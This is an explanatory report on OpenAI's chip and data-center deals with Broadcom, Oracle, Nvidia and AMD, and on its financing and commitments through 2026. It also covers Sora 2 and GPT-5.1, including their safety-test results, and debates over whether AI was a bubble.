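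Under the Broadcom deal, OpenAI designs its own chips, and Broadcom helps develop them and supplies them with networking equipment. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and finish all 10 GW by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). Unlike Nvidia and AMD, Broadcom announced no investment in OpenAI and offered it no shares. *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) described OpenAI as having agreed to buy the equipment. It is unclear how much of the 10 GW OpenAI must buy.

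On 24 June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, which is for running language models rather than training them. They said that going from the initial design to one ready for manufacture took nine months. Early tests suggested that the chip would do substantially more work per watt than the best existing chips, though the companies had tested it only in a laboratory.

OpenAI planned to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026 in data centers run by partners such as Microsoft, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). In November Su said OpenAI had chosen AMD's general-purpose processors to run alongside its first custom chips. So OpenAI was preparing complete systems, but by early December it was unclear whether any were in regular use.

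### How Oracle pays for OpenAI's data centers

Under its deal with OpenAI, Oracle takes on most of the early cost. It sells bonds and shares, and gets credit from its own suppliers (vendor financing), to develop data centers and fill them with chips. OpenAI then pays to use the data centers over several years, which should allow Oracle to repay its lenders and make a profit.

OpenAI and Oracle agreed on the 4.5 GW in July 2025. The agreement builds on Stargate, a project of up to $500 billion and 10 GW that also includes the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Broadcom in $10B deal to make custom AI chips*. Oracle's market value jumped by $244 billion when investors learned the contract's size.

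The arrangement means OpenAI does not have to borrow the money itself. But if OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to find other customers for several gigawatts of data centers, perhaps while demand for AI was falling.

Under pressure over its financing, Oracle announced on 20 November 2026, a minute after US markets closed, that it had secured all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract and that any reports to the contrary would be wrong. It did not say which reports it meant (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Earlier that month it had completed a $20 billion sale of debt and shares. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading following the announcement.

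Oracle also said that its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, was nearly complete. The next campus, Shackelford, had all its permits and was due to receive racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems within weeks. Nvidia and OpenAI had planned to use these systems for their first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI is getting them roughly on schedule, but through Oracle.

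Oracle's statement means that Oracle can afford to build, not that OpenAI can afford to pay for what Oracle builds. Oracle expects to spend more than it takes in until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which starts in December 2027. For the 2029 financial year, it is counting on more than $30 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment. Reaching that target probably depends heavily on OpenAI's payments.

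### What the $1.4 trillion included

By the end of October 2025, people were already putting OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion. The investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion of revenue could afford that much, and Altman replied that revenue was higher (Ma, 2025). On 6 November, Altman confirmed the total in a post on X, writing that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (Bort, 2025). In the same post, he denied that OpenAI wanted government guarantees for its data centers (The Decoder, 2025).

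Altman did not publish a list of the deals behind his total, but it cannot be a simple sum of the headline figures. The three chip deals cover 26 GW, which would cost about $1.3 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. The four cloud contracts add about $610 billion, bringing the sum to about $1.9 trillion.

That sum counts some computing capacity twice. If Oracle buys Nvidia chips for a data center that OpenAI uses, the chips could count toward both the Nvidia deal and the Oracle contract. AMD's filing expressly allows for such overlap, since chips that other companies buy on OpenAI's behalf count toward OpenAI's warrant. OpenAI also plans to put its Broadcom chips in Microsoft's data centers. Adding Stargate's $500 billion would count Oracle's part of that project again.

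At $50 billion per gigawatt, the $1.4 trillion would pay for 28 GW, which is close to the 26 GW in the chip deals. Altman's figure may therefore have been the full cost of all the capacity OpenAI hoped to use, whoever paid to build it. If so, it included construction costs that Oracle and others would pay first and recover from OpenAI over time, as well as the cost of Nvidia's 10 GW, for which there was only a letter of intent. Tunguz added up individual deals and got a lower total over a longer period, $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035.

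In February 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. That is less than half of the earlier $1.4 trillion, which covered eight years. Spread evenly, the earlier plan comes to $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 comes to $120 billion a year, about a third less. The real cut may have been smaller, because OpenAI probably expected to spend more in the later years, which the $600 billion leaves out.

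OpenAI's accounts provide the best public measure of what it owes. The Information reviewed them and found about $665 billion of purchase commitments at 31 March 2026, mostly for compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. That is slightly less than half of Altman's total but more than the reported spending plan, perhaps because some of the contracts run beyond 2030.

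The $665 billion is close to the $610 billion in the four cloud contracts. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had already used some of that capacity and had signed other contracts, including the $20 billion Cerebras deal. Still, the similar totals suggest that the cloud contracts make up most of what OpenAI has to pay, and that most of the 26 GW in the chip deals was not a firm obligation. OpenAI may also be able to cancel or renegotiate some of the contracts, whose full terms are not public.

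None of the $665 billion appears as debt on OpenAI's balance sheet, because a company does not normally record a liability for services it has agreed to buy but not yet received. On the same date OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. It spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. Oracle and other suppliers carry much of the debt for its data centers on their own balance sheets.

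Some of those suppliers also own part of OpenAI. About 72% of what OpenAI spends directly on providing its services goes to related parties such as Microsoft. Circular financing therefore continued after Nvidia scaled back its investment.

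## Could sales of products such as Sora 2 and GPT-5.1 justify the spending, or was AI a bubble?

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion in November 2026. But the company was still losing money, and its revenue stopped growing that autumn. Sora 2 earned very little, and OpenAI closed it within seven months. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5.1 and then on its successors, brought in far more. Whether OpenAI can pay for its computing depends largely on how much further such sales can grow.

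### Sora 2

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, and a free social app called Sora. People could join only by invitation, at first in the US and Canada. They typed a description and the app made a ten-second clip, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Other users could watch and remix the clip in a feed much like TikTok's.

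Users could appear in Sora videos by recording themselves once, following instructions that let OpenAI verify their identity. The recording created a "cameo", a reusable copy of their face and voice. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), users chose who else could use their cameo and could remove any video that included it. Cameo, a company that sells video greetings from celebrities, sued over the name, and OpenAI later changed it to "characters".

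Sora could use copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app* (2025), and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned that this invited lawsuits. Talent agencies and studios urged clients to opt out, Cartoon Brew reported. Three days after the launch, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" and a share of any revenue.

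The consent rules for cameos did not protect historical figures. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate complained, and on 16 October OpenAI stopped Sora from depicting him. It also let representatives of other dead public figures request the same restriction. The actor Bryan Cranston, who had never agreed to a cameo, complained through his union that Sora had reproduced his face and voice. On 20 October OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with him and the union, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

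Sora passed a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT had. Appfigures, which tracks app sales, estimated that monthly downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February, and that users spent a total of about $2.1 million in the app. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, so that total would have covered about two days. Altman had noticed the problem in the first week, when he wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, many for very small audiences.

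On 11 December Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters to Sora for three years and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The license did not cover actors' faces or voices. The deal still required final agreements, which the companies never signed. On 24 March 2026, before Disney had paid anything, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The company said that demand for compute was growing and that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The app shut down on 26 April.

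### GPT-5.1

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, after GPT-5 had drawn mixed reviews in August and many users had found it cold. The new model's two versions both had a warmer default tone, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025). GPT-5.1 Instant, the everyday model, could now automatically reason before answering a hard question. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model, took about half as long as its predecessor on the quickest tasks and twice as long on the slowest.

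Users could choose from eight styles, of which Professional, Candid and Quirky were new. OpenAI also began letting a few users adjust how warm or concise answers were and how many emojis they contained.

OpenAI had recently added two tests to its standard safety checks. One covers conversations in which users show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The other checks for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The table shows the share of answers that passed, as graded by a language model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

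| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |

The big improvement came with the October update to GPT-5, for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. GPT-5.1 Instant then reversed part of that improvement. OpenAI called the regression slight, but the failure rate more than doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The model's warmer tone may have contributed, though OpenAI did not identify a cause.

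OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so these figures are not failure rates in everyday use. Early measurements from real conversations suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but both results had low statistical confidence. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI had published very little about what the tests contain.

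### Google and the "code red"

Six days after GPT-5.1 came out, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to press reports. He told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

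OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly, announcing in January 2026 that it would start testing ads in ChatGPT. But it needed investors' money, while Google could pay for its AI with profits from search. OpenAI could not easily save money by slowing down, because its customers could switch to a rival with a better model.

### OpenAI's revenue and plans

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $8 billion more cash than it received, CNBC reported. Its accounting losses were larger, with Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) citing a net loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025 alone in a letter to Altman. Part of that loss was a noncash charge related to investors' rights to convert their interests into shares.

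The company prefers to quote annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Fortune reported that this figure passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion a year earlier.

OpenAI's internal plans, which Warren cited from press reports, projected revenue of $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030. The company expected to burn more than $140 billion between 2024 and 2029 and to become profitable in 2030. Altman was more optimistic in public, hinting at $100 billion by 2027, according to Ma. In February 2026 OpenAI raised its 2030 revenue forecast to more than $280 billion.

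Warren calculated that even if OpenAI met its earlier targets, its revenue would fall $300 billion short of its $1.4 trillion in commitments. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years. This leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, and any growth after 2030. But she also compared the commitments with all of OpenAI's revenue, without subtracting staff and other costs. Her estimate shows how much OpenAI's plans depended on growth, but it is too rough to show the size of the gap.

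### The "backstop" dispute

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* interviewer that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She spoke of "the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. When asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly".

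With such a guarantee, the government would repay lenders if the borrower could not. Lenders would then accept lower interest and finance more of the cost, while taxpayers took on the risk.

Hours later Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that the private sector and government both had to help build industrial capacity. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said that the US had at least five major developers of advanced models and that others would replace any that failed, ITPro reported.

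Altman replied on 6 November that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". If OpenAI got it wrong, he added, "that's on us", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). He made an exception for efforts to expand American chip manufacturing, and he wanted the government to build its own computing capacity, The Decoder (2025) reported. The next day, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

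The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman’s pants are totally on fire*, accused Altman of lying to the public. Critics pointed to a letter that Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, had sent to the White House nine days before Friar's interview. The letter does not directly contradict Altman, because Lehane asked for loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of goods such as transformers and processed metals, not for OpenAI's data centers.

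However, Lehane also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. Warren put the credit at 35%. If the full $50 billion cost of a gigawatt qualified, the credit would be worth $17.5 billion, and taxpayers would pay for it even if the project succeeded. Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI, but the company was asking for a different and possibly larger kind of help.

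In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argued that technology companies are not like banks, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley and none of them is too big to fail. This is more convincing for OpenAI than for the companies that build its data centers. Warren cited a *Financial Times* estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build the data centers, so a failure could also hurt the partners' lenders.

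### What people meant by a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices or investment that later income cannot support. In late 2025 people used the word for at least three claims: that AI shares were overpriced, that OpenAI could not pay for what it had ordered, and that AI was not useful enough to earn back its cost. Altman had told reporters in August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

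On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England warned of a growing risk that share prices would fall sharply. By some measures, US shares were almost as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000, and a few technology companies made up an unusually large part of the market. The same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also compared share prices to those of the dot-com boom.

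The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought that a crash was possible but unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because technology companies were paying for AI mostly with their own cash. He said AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US economic output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom. By December the Bank of England was less reassuring about debt, citing industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the big technology companies, mostly as loans.

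Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that the big cloud companies were overstating the profits behind their share prices by assuming they would use their chips for too many years. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them. If it spends $30 billion, assuming six years of use instead of three lowers its recorded cost from $10 billion to $5 billion in each of the first three years, which raises its profit by $5 billion a year. Burry estimated that the cloud companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

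Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers use chips for four to six years and that chips it sold in 2020 were still in heavy use. This is good evidence that old chips keep working, but weaker evidence that they will earn enough, because a data center with a limited power supply has good reason to replace them once newer chips do much more with the same electricity. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in November that he saw no bubble, and the company reported record quarterly sales of $57 billion.

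### Was AI useful enough to pay for?

Skeptics in 2025 often cited a report from MIT's NANDA project, which found that 95% of organizations had seen no measurable return from generative AI. The report relied on a few hundred interviews, survey responses and public examples, mostly from early trials.

Sales in 2026 are strong evidence that AI was useful. OpenAI said its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Anthropic won so many business customers that it went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

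Customers might still buy less if prices had to cover the full cost of developing the models. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in during the third quarter of 2026. Its operating loss that quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Next Web reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion.

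### Were AI shares overpriced?

The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell almost 8% between late October and 20 November 2025. It recovered and rose much further in 2026. On 5 November 2026 it fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue and a Senate hearing with Huang, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12%.

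The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, according to Xinhua, about 5% higher than on the day of the Bank of England's warning. Investors who sold on the warning and stayed out until December 2026 missed only a small gain. This supports the view that prices were too high in the autumn of 2026, but the Nasdaq did not collapse as it did after 2000, when it lost more than three-quarters of its value.

OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. That is 25 times its annualized revenue, about the same multiple as at the end of 2025. Investors could justify the multiple in 2025 because sales had more than tripled in a year, but it is harder to defend if sales have stopped growing.

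### Can OpenAI pay?

In March 2026 OpenAI completed a funding round with $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Amazon had pledged $50 billion of this and Nvidia $30 billion. Both also sell to OpenAI, so their investment is weaker evidence of its prospects than outside investors' money would be.

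OpenAI found it harder to raise money in the autumn. It had hoped for at least $30 billion but cut its target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By 7 November it had raised $11 billion, at a valuation below the $1.4 trillion it first wanted (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). It was still struggling to complete the round in early December.

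According to Forlini's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's annualized revenue had by then been flat for two months and was about 20% below its internal target, partly because its latest model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received. OpenAI said that it was growing rapidly and that its advertising business was expanding. Its revenue would have to grow by more than 50% a year for four years to reach $280 billion by 2030.

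OpenAI had enough money for the near term. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. If the $130 billion is all cash or easy to sell, it would last almost three years at that rate. But the rate is likely to rise, because OpenAI will owe more to its cloud suppliers as they finish its data centers.

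A stock market listing could bring in much more. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and has filed confidentially, which lets regulators review its accounts before the public sees them. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its own listing, and its shares were trading 45% above the offer price on 4 December. Investors are still willing to pay for AI companies, but Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor for business customers.
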